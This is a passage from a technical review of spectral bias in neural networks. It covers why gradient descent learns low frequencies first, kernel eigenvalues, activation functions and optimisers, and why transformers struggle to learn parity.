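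The Jacobi method, a traditional way to solve equations on a grid, reduces error step by step, as network training does, but it mostly removes high frequencies first. On a grid with 100 intervals, each step multiplies the error in the lowest-frequency wave by 0.9995 and the error in a wave with 25 times that frequency by 0.71. After 100 steps, 95 per cent of the low-frequency error remains and almost none of the high-frequency error does. *Frequency Principle* trains a network to remove the low-frequency errors, then switches to the Jacobi method for the high-frequency ones.

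The strength of the bias depends on the network's activation function. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* explains that the bias is stronger with smooth functions such as tanh than with ReLU, which has a kink that makes abrupt changes easier to produce. But the activation function cannot be the whole cause, because *FreIE* (2025) reports the same preference for low frequencies in linear forecasting models, which have no non-linear step.

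Some network designs weaken the bias considerably. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) learn the shape of their non-linear functions instead of using a fixed one such as the ReLU. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which KANs captured high-frequency signals within a few training steps, unlike conventional networks. However, KANs can be less stable to train and more sensitive to noise. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also reports that the bias returns when the inputs are autocorrelated, meaning that each value resembles the ones just before it, as successive temperature readings do.

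### Exceptions and reversals

Large initial weights can stop a network from learning low frequencies first. *Frequency Principle* trained a network on a photograph, drawing its initial parameters with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the main frequencies converged from low to high. With a standard deviation of 1, they converged in no clear order. The network fitted the pixels it was trained on, but its output was very noisy at the pixels in between. A network with large weights starts with a rapidly fluctuating output, and training on some of the pixels does not necessarily remove the fluctuations elsewhere.

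Zhai reversed the order by making the network's initial output a high-frequency wave. The network had 100 hidden units and learned from 100 points on a sphere. High-frequency components converged before low-frequency ones, both when the target was zero everywhere and when it was a sum of two waves. The set-up is artificial, however, because it introduces a large high-frequency error before training begins.

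The loss can also favour high frequencies, for example by penalising errors in the slope of the output as well as in its value, as losses for solving differential equations often do. The slope of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), so in the squared slope error, a wave of frequency 10 counts 100 times as much as an equally tall wave of frequency 1. Xu and colleagues explain that the order in which frequencies are learned then depends on whether this weighting outweighs the network's own bias towards low frequencies. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists losses of this general kind and special starting weights among the ways to tune the strength of the bias.

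In another exception, a network learns a fast wave but not a slower one. The units in a network normally add an adjustable constant to their weighted sums. Basri and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network without these constants, with its inputs on a circle or sphere, cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or more. It can learn cos(4θ) but not cos(3θ), however long it trains. In one test, they fixed the first layer's weights and fitted the second layer to 51 points from cos(3θ). The network matched every point by combining even frequencies, but it was badly wrong between the points. Adding the constants back allows the network to learn the odd frequencies.

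A more important question for practice is whether spectral bias explains which images a classifier learns first. Networks of different designs learn to classify the images in a dataset in much the same order. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, reasoned that if spectral bias were responsible, networks should first learn the images surrounded by others of the same class, because a smooth function can classify them correctly. They scored each image by how many of its nearest neighbours shared its class. When they measured nearness by raw pixel values, the correlation between this score and how early networks learned the image was 0.46 for a small set of mammal pictures, but it disappeared for a larger subset of ImageNet.

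When Hacohen and Weinshall measured nearness in the network's last hidden layer, the correlation for the mammal pictures rose to 0.85, and it was substantial for all the datasets they tried. These correlations are partly a product of training, since training a classifier tends to group images of the same class together in that layer. They conclude that spectral bias appears in the representation the network has learned, but does not necessarily determine how the network learns it.

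They found that a different bias matters more early in training. Networks first rely on the directions along which the images vary most, whatever the labels are. To test this, they rescaled the images to vary equally in every direction. Among the fifth of images learned fastest, the agreement between the orders in which separately trained networks learned them then fell by about half. Over all the images, it fell much less.

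*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that learning low frequencies first is a special case of learning the dominant patterns in the data first. Its analysis covers very deep networks in a simplified, linear regime. In its example, the first layer converts a single number into a set of waves, and a setting, μ, determines which frequencies dominate. The network learns low frequencies first when μ is zero, but otherwise it learns frequencies near μ before the low ones. If this holds for practical networks, how early they learn a fine distinction will depend on how prominent the distinction is in the features they receive, as well as on how abruptly the output has to change.

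## Why gradient descent fits smooth components faster

A training step that corrects the network's output for one input also shifts its output for similar inputs in the same direction. This speeds up learning if those inputs need the same correction, but cancels most of the progress if they need the opposite one. For very wide networks, this leads to a formula for how long each component of a target takes to learn.

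### From one training step to a rate of decay

Take n training inputs and let the loss be half the mean squared error, L = (1/2n) Σ rⱼ², where rⱼ is the residual at input xⱼ. (The half simplifies the algebra.) The slope of the loss with respect to one parameter, θₚ, is

∂L/∂θₚ = (1/n) Σ rⱼ · ∂f(xⱼ)/∂θₚ

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over the training inputs. Gradient descent changes θₚ by −ε times this slope. If the step is small, the output at an input x changes by the sum of all these parameter changes, each multiplied by that parameter's effect on f(x):

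change in f(x) = −(ε/n) Σ K(x, xⱼ) · rⱼ

K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

The sum in the second line runs over all the parameters. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another.

For example, suppose K is 1 for each of two training inputs, A and B, with itself and 0.9 for A with B. The network starts by outputting 0 for both inputs, and ε is 1. If both targets are +1, the first step raises the output for A by ½(1 + 0.9) = 0.95. If the target is +1 for A and −1 for B, the output for A rises by only ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.05, because the correction for B almost cancels the correction for A.

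Any pair of residuals is a mixture of two patterns, one with the same value on both inputs and one with opposite values. Each step removes 95 per cent of the first pattern and 5 per cent of the second. These patterns are the modes, and 0.95 and 0.05 are their eigenvalues. With n inputs there are n modes, and if K stays fixed, each shrinks at its own rate. For a mode with eigenvalue λ, the share of the error left after t steps is

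(1 − ελ)ᵗ ≈ exp(−ελt)

so the time needed to reduce the error to a share δ of its starting value is about ln(1/δ)/(ελ). For 5 per cent, that is 3/(ελ). In the example, the shared pattern takes one step to fall to 5 per cent and the opposite pattern takes 59.

The size of the component does not appear in this formula. This fits Rahaman and colleagues' experiment, in which the network learned the slow waves first even when the fast ones were taller.

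A higher learning rate does not remove the gap. If ε is more than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, each step overshoots so far in the fastest mode that the error grows. In the example, this limit is about 2.1, and with ε = 2 the opposite pattern still takes 29 steps. The number of steps the slowest mode needs therefore depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* that only a few eigenvalues are large in practice, so most modes converge slowly.

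### Eigenvalues on the circle

To turn eigenvalues into learning times for waves, we need to know which modes the kernel has. Basri and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are spread evenly around a circle. Only the first layer's weights change during training. The kernel then depends only on the angle θ between two inputs:

K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − θ)/4π

The kernel is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/8 for inputs at right angles and 0 for inputs on opposite sides of the circle. Because it depends only on the angle between inputs, its modes are the waves sin(kθ) and cos(kθ). Each training step in effect changes the network's output in proportion to a weighted average of the residual over neighbouring inputs. Fast waves nearly cancel in that average, so the network learns them slowly.

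Up to a common factor, the eigenvalues are 1/π² + 1/8 for k = 1, (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k, and 1/(π²k²) for odd k ≥ 3. For large k, the even formula also approaches 1/(π²k²), so learning time grows as the square of the frequency.

| Frequency | Eigenvalue | Learning time relative to frequency 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 217 |
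| 31 | 0.00011 | 2,147 |

A component of frequency 31 takes (31/3)² ≈ 107 times as long to learn as one of frequency 3. This assumes that the units have trainable bias terms. Without them, the eigenvalues for odd frequencies of 3 or more are zero.

Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on one wave at a time, using 1,001 points on a circle, and counting the epochs until the error fell to 5 per cent of its starting value. Under the theory, this time should grow as the frequency k raised to the power 2. They measured a power of 1.94 for a two-layer network, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections (which carry a layer's input past it unchanged). A two-layer network without adjustable constants gave 2.15 on the frequencies it could learn. A test with cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover, gave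 2.34. The match is good for networks much deeper than the one in the theory, although each target was a single wave. The lowest frequencies took slightly longer than predicted because the starting weights affected them more.

The same eigenvalues give an upper limit on the error for new inputs. For a single wave of frequency k learned from n examples, this limit is proportional to k/√n, so keeping it constant while moving from frequency 3 to frequency 31 takes about 107 times as many examples. A network may need fewer, because its error can be below the limit.

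### More dimensions, and why natural data is different

On the ordinary sphere, the theory predicts that learning time grows as the cube of the frequency. Basri and colleagues measured exponents of 2.74 and 2.87 for two-layer networks and 3.13 for a deep one. The extra factor of k compared with the circle arises because a sphere has 2k + 1 harmonics of degree k, while a circle has only two waves of frequency k. The kernel's strength at each degree is divided among these harmonics, so the strength per harmonic shrinks as k grows.

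By the cube rule, a degree-31 component takes about 1,100 times as long to fit as a degree-3 component. The exact eigenvalues of this kernel give a ratio of about 770, because the rule is accurate only at higher frequencies.

In general, the power equals the number of coordinates of each input, which is 2 for points on a circle and 3 for points on an ordinary sphere. Mathematicians call the circle S¹ and the ordinary sphere S², after the dimension of the curve or surface, so the power on Sᵈ is d + 1. Basri and colleagues' summary gives the power as d, which does not match their own results for the circle and the sphere.

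This rule does not apply to photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so under it, doubling the frequency would multiply the learning time by 2³⁰⁷², yet networks learn to classify these images well. One reason is that the rule holds only for frequencies far above the number of coordinates. Another is that it assumes inputs are spread evenly over the whole sphere, whereas photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images and vary much more in some directions than in others. The general formula still applies, but researchers have to compute its modes and eigenvalues from the data.

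### The role of the activation function

The power of 2 on the circle comes from the ReLU. The eigenvalue for frequency k depends on the squared amplitude of that frequency in each derivative ∂f/∂θₚ, summed over the parameters. A small change to a first-layer weight changes the output only where that unit is active, so the derivative jumps at the point where the ReLU switches on. A jump contains waves of every frequency, with amplitudes proportional to 1/k, which become 1/k² when squared.

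Hong and colleagues analysed ReLU networks with inputs from an interval, training only the output weights. The derivative of the network's output with respect to each of these weights is a ReLU, which has a kink but no jump. The Fourier amplitudes of a kink fall as 1/k² with frequency k, so the kernel's eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴. They proved that the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues grows as the fourth power of the number of units, so in this set-up ten times as many units makes the slowest mode 10,000 times slower relative to the fastest. When both layers train, their kernels add, and the hidden-layer kernel dominates at high frequencies because its eigenvalues fall only as 1/k².

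A smooth function such as tanh has no jumps or kinks, so its high-frequency content falls off much faster than ReLU's. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency for ReLU networks but exponentially for smooth activation functions. If the eigenvalues fell as e⁻ᵏ, for example, frequency 31 would take more than a trillion times as long to learn as frequency 3, compared with 107 times as long for the ReLU network on the circle.

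Their own experiments fit this. They trained small networks to recover functions from theoretical physics, using each function's value at a single point and a symmetry that infinitely many functions satisfy. The correct functions were very smooth, and networks with tanh or a similar smooth activation function typically came within a few per cent of them. ReLU networks produced rougher outputs and did worse.

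A second account of spectral bias starts from smoothness and does not need a fixed kernel. In Luo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks*, the central quantity is the share of the change in the loss that comes from frequencies above some cutoff η. The reasoning has three steps:

1. If the activation function is smooth, then so are the network's output and its derivatives with respect to the parameters.
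2. Smooth functions have little content at high frequencies.
3. Gradient descent can change the output only through those derivatives, so a small part of each change is at high frequencies.

For squared error early in training, the share is at most Cη⁻ᵐ, where η is the cutoff and C is a constant. For ReLU, m is 1, so doubling the cutoff halves the limit. For tanh, m can be any whole number. With m = 10, doubling the cutoff divides the limit by 1,024, although C may be larger for larger m. Luo and colleagues prove similar limits for later stages of training, but not for ReLU.

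This account applies to networks of any width and depth and to many loss functions, but its predictions are weaker than those of the kernel account. It limits the combined effect of all frequencies above a cutoff but does not determine how long any one frequency takes to learn. The constant C depends on how large the parameters become, which may help explain why large initial weights can remove the usual order. A tanh unit with a very large weight is almost a step function, so it behaves smoothly only at extremely high frequencies. The theorems also require the target to be as smooth as the activation function, which rules out targets that jump, such as a classifier's labels.

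If smooth or one-sided activation functions cause the bias, replacing them should weaken it. Hong and colleagues tried the "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. Each unit then affects only a short stretch of the input, so a correction at one point hardly changes the output far away. They proved that, with suitable scaling, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues stays bounded for any number of units. In one test, they trained networks with 8,000 units to fit sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The tanh and ReLU networks learned the slow waves first, but the Hat network showed no such order.

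The networks in that comparison differed in their initial weights as well as their activation functions. The initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 in the Hat network and 0.1 in the others, and larger initial weights can weaken spectral bias by themselves. The proof is better evidence that the activation function matters, although it covers only networks with a fixed first layer.

### Uneven data

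The formulas for the circle and the sphere assume evenly spread inputs. In real data, some kinds of input are much more common than others, which changes the eigenvalues. Each training example adds a term to the sum that determines each gradient step, so a region with three times as many examples produces three times as much correction. The correction for a high-frequency error comes mainly from nearby examples, so a network learns a high-frequency pattern about three times as quickly in that region.

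The two-input example shows how rarity and similarity combine. Suppose a training set contains many copies of A and B. The table gives the number of steps needed, at a learning rate of 1, to reduce the slowest mode to 5 per cent of its starting value.

| | Half the examples are B | One example in 100 is B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B unrelated (K = 0) | 5 | 299 |
| A and B similar (K = 0.9) | 59 | 1,589 |

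Making B rare slows learning 60-fold if the inputs are unrelated and 27-fold if they are similar. Making the inputs similar slows learning 12-fold if B is common and 5-fold if it is rare. In this example rarity matters more than similarity, but learning is slowest with both. An instruction with an unusual "not" could be both rare and similar to the same instruction without it, and adding examples of it would speed up learning even if the kernel stayed the same.

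### What a model can represent and how fast it learns

A network may lack a high-frequency component because it learns that component slowly or because it cannot represent it. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) separates these causes for models that output a weighted sum of fixed functions, called features, and learn only the weights. A very wide network behaves almost like such a model. Its features are the derivatives ∂f/∂θₚ, which hardly change during training.

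Wang and Gu split a model's response to a wave of frequency k into two factors:

response = capacity × speed

Capacity is the share of the wave's squared size that the features can reproduce. Speed is an average of the eigenvalues of the modes that make up the reproducible part. If a model with a capacity of 0.1 trains on a single wave, the wave in its output will grow to a tenth of the correct height and stop, however long training continues. If the speed is high, it will reach that height almost at once. Someone who saw only that nine-tenths of the height was missing might think the model was learning slowly, although it had already learned all it could of the wave.

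The distinction between capacity and speed matters most at very high frequencies. For a fixed, finite set of features, Wang and Gu show that capacity falls towards zero as the frequency rises, under mild conditions on the features. Speed generally approaches a positive limit instead. So when such a model fails to fit an extremely fast wave, the main cause is usually a lack of capacity, which more or different features can fix but more training cannot.

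They also show that gradient descent does not always fit lower frequencies faster. In one of their examples, the features are waves of equal size, with frequencies up to 20 in each direction. With a learning rate of 0.01, every step removes 1 per cent of the error at every frequency, so after 100 steps the model has learned 63 per cent of each. Rescaling the features can reverse the usual order. If a model's output is a·sin(x) + b·3sin(5x) and training adjusts a and b, the higher-frequency wave has nine times the eigenvalue of the other, so the model learns it first. Networks with suitable input encodings or learned features can benefit from the same effect.

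The usual order did appear when Wang and Gu tested other features. One model used Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves, and the other used waves whose size decreased with frequency. They trained both on the sum of a slow wave and one 19 times as fast. The error in the slow wave fell below 10 per cent of its starting value, and stayed there, after 6 steps in the polynomial model and 8 in the wave model. The error in the fast wave took 111 and 47 steps, respectively.

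To find how often their theory could predict the order, they compared all 496 pairs of 32 frequencies. The calculated limits on learning time determined the order in 206 pairs for the polynomials and 317 for the shrinking waves, and the lower frequency came first in all of them. The limits were too loose to determine the order of the remaining pairs, so those pairs are not exceptions.

When a target contains several waves, errors in one can also disturb another, because the modes of training are generally mixtures of waves. The error in one wave can fall below a threshold and later rise above it again. If one wave is much taller than the others, this interference can change the order in which they are learned. The simple formula, in which size makes no difference, holds exactly only for the modes.

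### When the kernel changes

The exponential formula assumes that the kernel stays nearly fixed, which is true of extremely wide networks because each parameter needs to move only slightly. The theorem behind Basri and colleagues' predictions requires the number of units to grow as the seventh power of the number of training examples, which is about 10²¹ for their 1,001 points. Their two-layer networks on the circle had 4,000 units, and their deep networks had 256 per layer. The predictions therefore held for networks far narrower than the theorem requires, but the experiments used small networks and simple waves, and Basri and colleagues leave open how far the theory applies to large practical systems.

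In narrower networks the kernel changes as the network learns. The formula for a single small step still holds, but the modes and their eigenvalues shift from one step to the next, so a distinction that starts with a small eigenvalue can acquire a larger one. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* explains that how far a network departs from fixed-kernel behavior depends on its ratio of depth to width. A small but non-zero ratio allows the network to learn new features, while a large one can make the kernel erratic.

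The starting weights also affect the kernel. The same paper proves that in infinitely wide and deep networks with carefully balanced initial weights, the kernel is proportional to how similarly the untrained network represents two inputs in its last layer. If the untrained network gives two sentences nearly the same representation, gradient descent will be slow to separate them, even if their meanings differ.

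### Changing the optimiser

Plain gradient descent removes the error in each mode at a rate proportional to that mode's eigenvalue, but other optimisers can change these rates. Jiang and colleagues studied two methods that use information about how parameters interact. The Levenberg–Marquardt method replaces the rate λ with λ/(μ + λ), where μ is a setting. In the two-input example, with μ = 0.05, the eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.05 become rates of 0.95 and 0.5, so the 19-fold gap shrinks to less than twofold. The Gauss–Newton method gives every mode the same rate, except that it leaves out modes whose eigenvalues are so small that they would cause numerical errors. Those modes typically have the highest frequencies. In their experiments, both methods sped up learning at all frequencies, and Gauss–Newton removed the errors at a uniform rate.

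Jiang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with enlarged initial weights, which make networks fit the training images long before they do well on new ones. Levenberg–Marquardt, which removes the bias, shortened this delay but ended with lower accuracy on new images than ordinary optimisers. Switching to an ordinary optimiser partway through training restored the accuracy. Jiang and colleagues suggest that faster methods such as Levenberg–Marquardt keep a network close to the regime where the kernel is fixed and the network does not develop useful new features.

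Adam, a far more common optimiser, does not account for how parameters interact, but its separate step size for each parameter should in principle weaken the bias somewhat. Ghosh and colleagues looked for rougher outputs with Adam and found none, but nearly all their runs used it, so they had little to compare with. Hong and colleagues also trained their networks with Adam, and the tanh and ReLU networks still learned slow waves first, so Adam does not remove the bias in simple networks like these.

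Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, makes a larger change. The gradient for a layer's weights is a matrix, and any matrix is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths. Muon gives all these patterns the same strength before taking a step, so a weak pattern changes the weights as much as a strong one.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in linear networks. Gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first, and the delay before each is inversely proportional to its strength. Simplified Muon learns them all at once and at the same speed, so it finishes the weaker ones first. If one component is four times as strong as another, the delay before gradient descent learns the weaker one is four times as long, while simplified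 Muon finishes the weaker one in half the time it takes to finish the stronger one.

These components differ in how strongly they appear in the data, not in frequency, so the result is more relevant to rare or faint distinctions than to rapidly varying functions. It still shows that the choice of optimiser can affect which parts of a target a network learns early, even with the same data and network.

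Learning everything at once can be a disadvantage. Dragutinović and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit, then tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with ordinary gradient descent reached higher accuracy than those trained with Muon, because they relied on the shape of the digit for longer. When it was bright, gradient descent learned to use it early and Muon did better. In another experiment, a network had to apply one rule across seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only some of the pairings. With gradient descent, it learned the shared rule and handled the unseen pairings. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairings perfectly but failed on the others, because it had memorised each pairing separately.

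## Transformers and functions that depend on every token

The theory and experiments so far mostly concern plain networks that receive a fixed list of numbers. Transformers receive a sequence of tokens and represent each token as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average of all the tokens' lists for each token and adds it to that token's list. A small plain network then transforms each list separately.

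Parity is the best-studied hard case for transformers, and it has the highest possible average sensitivity. A transformer can represent parity, but training often fails to produce weights that compute it.

### A hard rule made of easy parts

Hahn and Rofin describe a way to compute parity using only majority votes and comparisons of position, both of which transformers learn easily. For each 1 in the string, the method checks whether more than half of all the ones lie at or before that position. The number of ones is odd exactly when the answer is yes for more than half of the ones. With three ones, the answers are no, yes and yes, so the number is odd. With four, they are no, no, yes and yes, which is a tie, so the number is even.

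Transformers learn parity only when the strings are fairly short. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), transformers learned the parity of strings of up to 20 bits but failed at 40 bits with 30,000 training strings. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one token at a time, learned the 40-bit version easily.

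Theories about what transformers can represent do not explain this failure, because under these theories transformers can represent parity. Other theoretical work bounds how much a single token can affect a transformer's output. These bounds predict that both parity and FIRST (outputting the first bit) are hard, but transformers learn FIRST easily. Hahn and Rofin instead study how precisely the weights must be set.

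### How one bit can change the output

Suppose attention gives equal weight to 100 bits, each +1 or −1. Flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.02, but if the network is computing parity, the flip must reverse the output. A transformer can compute FIRST by giving nearly all the weight to the first token. It cannot do the same for every token at once, because attention weights add up to 1.

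The network therefore has to amplify small changes, which it can do with large weights or with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation is a standard step that subtracts the mean of a token's list from each number in it and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. For example, the list (3.00, 3.01) becomes (−1, 1). If the second number falls by 0.02, the list becomes (3.00, 2.99) and the result flips to (1, −1). The same fall in the list (0, 10) leaves the result at (−1, 1). The amplification, or blow-up, is large only when the numbers in the list are nearly equal.

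Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs at least one of these two kinds of amplification to compute a sensitive function:

C × (average squared blow-up) ≥ S/√(n log n) − H/n

Here S is the average sensitivity, n is the length of the string and H is the number of attention calculations, called heads, in each layer. C depends on the weights and grows exponentially with some of them. The last term is negligible for long strings. For parity, S equals n, so the right-hand side is about 4.7 for 100 bits and 33 for 10,000 bits. If the weights stay the same size, the average squared blow-up may have to grow without limit as strings get longer. For MAJORITY, the right-hand side is about 0.4 for 100 bits and falls slowly as strings get longer, while for FIRST it falls quickly. Neither function therefore needs a larger blow-up for longer strings.

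The experiments showed the predicted trade-off. Among transformers trained on parity, those with smaller weights had a larger blow-up, and longer strings required larger weights or a larger blow-up. For the less sensitive functions, string length made no visible difference.

### Solutions that small changes destroy

A network that relies on a large blow-up is fragile. The blow-up requires a list of nearly equal numbers, and a small random change to the weights will almost always push those numbers further apart. This shrinks the blow-up and makes the network less sensitive to its input. A function with low sensitivity cannot be close to parity, so the network's answers change substantially.

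Hahn and Rofin turn this reasoning into a theorem about sharpness. To measure sharpness, move all the parameters a small distance in a random direction and take the average squared change in the output, over all strings and directions. For very long strings, they prove that

sharpness ≥ S/(2n) − (a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider)

provided that the lists are more than 12 times as long as the network is deep. Practical models meet this condition easily. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. If the outputs are exactly +1 or −1, the 2 disappears from the formula, so the limit is close to 1 for parity. A network that output zero for every string would have the same average squared error. For FIRST and MAJORITY, S/n falls towards zero, so the theorem allows their solutions to be flat.

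At a given length, such as 20 bits, a small enough change to the parameters leaves every parity answer intact. But the theorem implies that a change of any fixed size, however small, causes errors on sufficiently long strings. In this sense, the solutions for parity are isolated points in parameter space. This also helps to explain why transformers trained on the parity of short strings usually fail on longer ones, since even a slight deviation from the exact solution becomes a large error as the strings grow.

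To test the prediction, Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers on parity, MAJORITY, FIRST and the average of the bits, for lengths from 4 to 30, with ten random starts for each function and length. They then measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the parameters. For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit, and at 30 bits it was close to the theoretical limit of 1. For MAJORITY it rose by 0.0018 per bit, and for the other two functions it hardly changed. They discarded runs that did not learn the function, so these figures don't show how often training succeeded.

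They also followed 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity. The loss dropped suddenly, and sharpness jumped at the same moment. This is what we would expect if training has to find a narrow minimum in an otherwise flat loss landscape, but it does not show how gradient descent finds that minimum or why other runs fail to find it.

Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorems describe the loss landscape and not the path that training takes through it. The theorems also concern only very long inputs, functions with a single output, and encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. Most language models that generate text are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the theorems may not hold for them.

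### What a limit theorem can rule out

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, prove a stronger result about long inputs. They count the strings at which no single flip changes the output, rather than measuring average sensitivity. A transformer with randomly drawn parameters almost surely has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings once the input length N is large enough. Here D is the length of each token's list and L is the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so a transformer with randomly drawn parameters almost surely fails to compute it when N is large. MAJORITY has exponentially many, because most strings are not close to a tie, so the theorem does not rule it out.

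However, FIRST also has no such strings, because flipping the first bit always changes the output. The theorem therefore rules out FIRST too, even though FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1 and Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. A transformer with fixed weights cannot keep nearly all its attention on one token as the number of tokens grows without limit, but it can at any length likely to occur in practice.

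For a transformer the size of Hahn and Rofin's, with D = 128 and L = 2, the theorem's formula gives N^26.75. Below about 200 bits, that is more than the total number of strings, so the theorem cannot apply. But transformers already struggle with parity at 40 bits. The limit theorems may describe the right mechanism, but they do not by themselves explain failures at such short lengths.

The theorem also concerns random parameters, but gradient descent does not choose parameters at random. Kövér and colleagues studied training through experiments, in which the trained transformers still favoured low sensitivity and did not reach the correct pattern of sensitivity for parity.

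### Low sensitivity before and after training

The bias towards low sensitivity is present before training begins. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew random weights for transformers and LSTMs and measured how often flipping a bit of the input, usually a 20-bit string, changed the output. If every function were equally likely, a flip would change the output about half the time. When they drew the weights from a wide range, transformers were heavily skewed towards functions whose output almost never changed, much more so than LSTMs. With the usual starting weights, both had low sensitivity, though transformers' was somewhat lower.

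Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers learned much less sensitive functions than the LSTMs. Both ended up fitting every label, so their functions differed only on strings outside the training set.

Hahn and Rofin tested how transformers label strings they weren't trained on, using strings short enough to check every one. They created random functions of ten bits, trained a transformer on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings, and then had it label all of them. The resulting function was less sensitive than the true one, and the fewer examples the transformer had seen, the less sensitive it was. They then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, with labels from either the true function or the first transformer. Training on the first transformer's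 labels led to flatter solutions, as the theory predicts.

A random function has no pattern, so no method could have predicted the missing labels better than chance. The experiment therefore shows which kind of function transformers tend to learn when more than one fits the training data, but not that this tendency makes them less accurate. The tendency lowers accuracy when the true function is sensitive and there are too few training data to force the network to fit it.

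The same bias toward low sensitivity can help when the true function depends on few bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the parity of four bits hidden among 40. Transformers learned the rule even when 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training data and did little better than chance on new strings. The researchers do not think the bias directly explains the transformers' success, since a network still has to discover which four bits matter.

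Haris and colleagues report that Vasudeva and colleagues extended average sensitivity from strings of bits to other kinds of input and used it to track grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data.

Haris and colleagues, who proposed replacing average sensitivity with noise stability, also used noise stability in training. They added a loss term that rewards a transformer for giving similar outputs when all its inputs receive a little noise. The term reduced the training needed for good performance on new data by about 35 per cent on small algorithmic tasks, such as modular addition and sparse parity, and by about 75 per cent on predicting the next token of text. A stronger preference for stable functions can therefore speed up learning, at least when a stable function fits the task.

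They also found that the stability of a single attention layer depends on its weights. If the matrix that compares tokens is the identity, then in a very wide layer each token attends almost entirely to itself. The layer behaves like a linear function, and correlated inputs produce equally correlated outputs. If the matrix is random, each token attends to one other token, more or less arbitrarily, and the output is less stable because noise can change which token that is.

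### Transformers and plain networks on noisy parities

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain networks on parities of varying length. In each task, only half the bits in a string determined the label. The network had to find that half, and an 18-bit string has 48,620 possible halves. Both types of network had three layers, and most runs lasted up to 10,000 steps of 256 strings each. Paren repeated every experiment at least five times.

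As one would expect, the plain networks did better with more data. They reliably learned parities of up to 16 bits from 8,000 training strings and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformers, however, did best with 8,000 strings and worse with more. The table gives their accuracy on new strings, where 50 per cent is chance.

| Training strings | 16 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, 10,000 steps | 18 bits, steps in proportion to data |
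|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 90.2% | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 100.0% | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 99.6% | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 73.6% | 50.1% | 100.0% |
| 240,000 | not tested | not tested | 100.0% |
| New strings at every step | 50.1% | 50.0% | not tested |

For 8,000 strings, the number of steps is the same in both 18-bit columns, so the gap between 75.7 and 70.5 per cent roughly shows how much the results vary between runs.

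Low accuracy has two causes here. With 2,400 strings, 18 bits and 10,000 steps, the transformer was right on 99 per cent of its training strings, so it had memorised them without finding the rule. With 80,000 strings it was right on only 51 per cent of them, so it had learned almost nothing. When Paren allowed ten times as many steps, accuracy rose from chance to 100 per cent. The target and its sensitivity had not changed, so the transformer could learn the parity at 18 bits but needed more steps to do it.

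More varied data slowed the transformers' learning even when every string appeared equally often. With 22 bits, they reached 90 per cent accuracy on the training strings after 30,000 steps with 24,000 strings, but only 77 per cent after 300,000 steps with 240,000 strings. Paren suggests that varied data make the useful part of each gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but does not test this explanation. Starting with a tenth of the data and switching to the full set for the last tenth of training worked better than using the full set throughout.

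In other experiments, the label did not match the bits in up to 40 per cent of the training examples. Transformers handled this noise better than plain networks, which often memorised the wrong labels, but they handled longer parities worse. However, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trapped by simplicity* that low-sensitivity bias makes transformers fail on some functions when the inputs are noisy.

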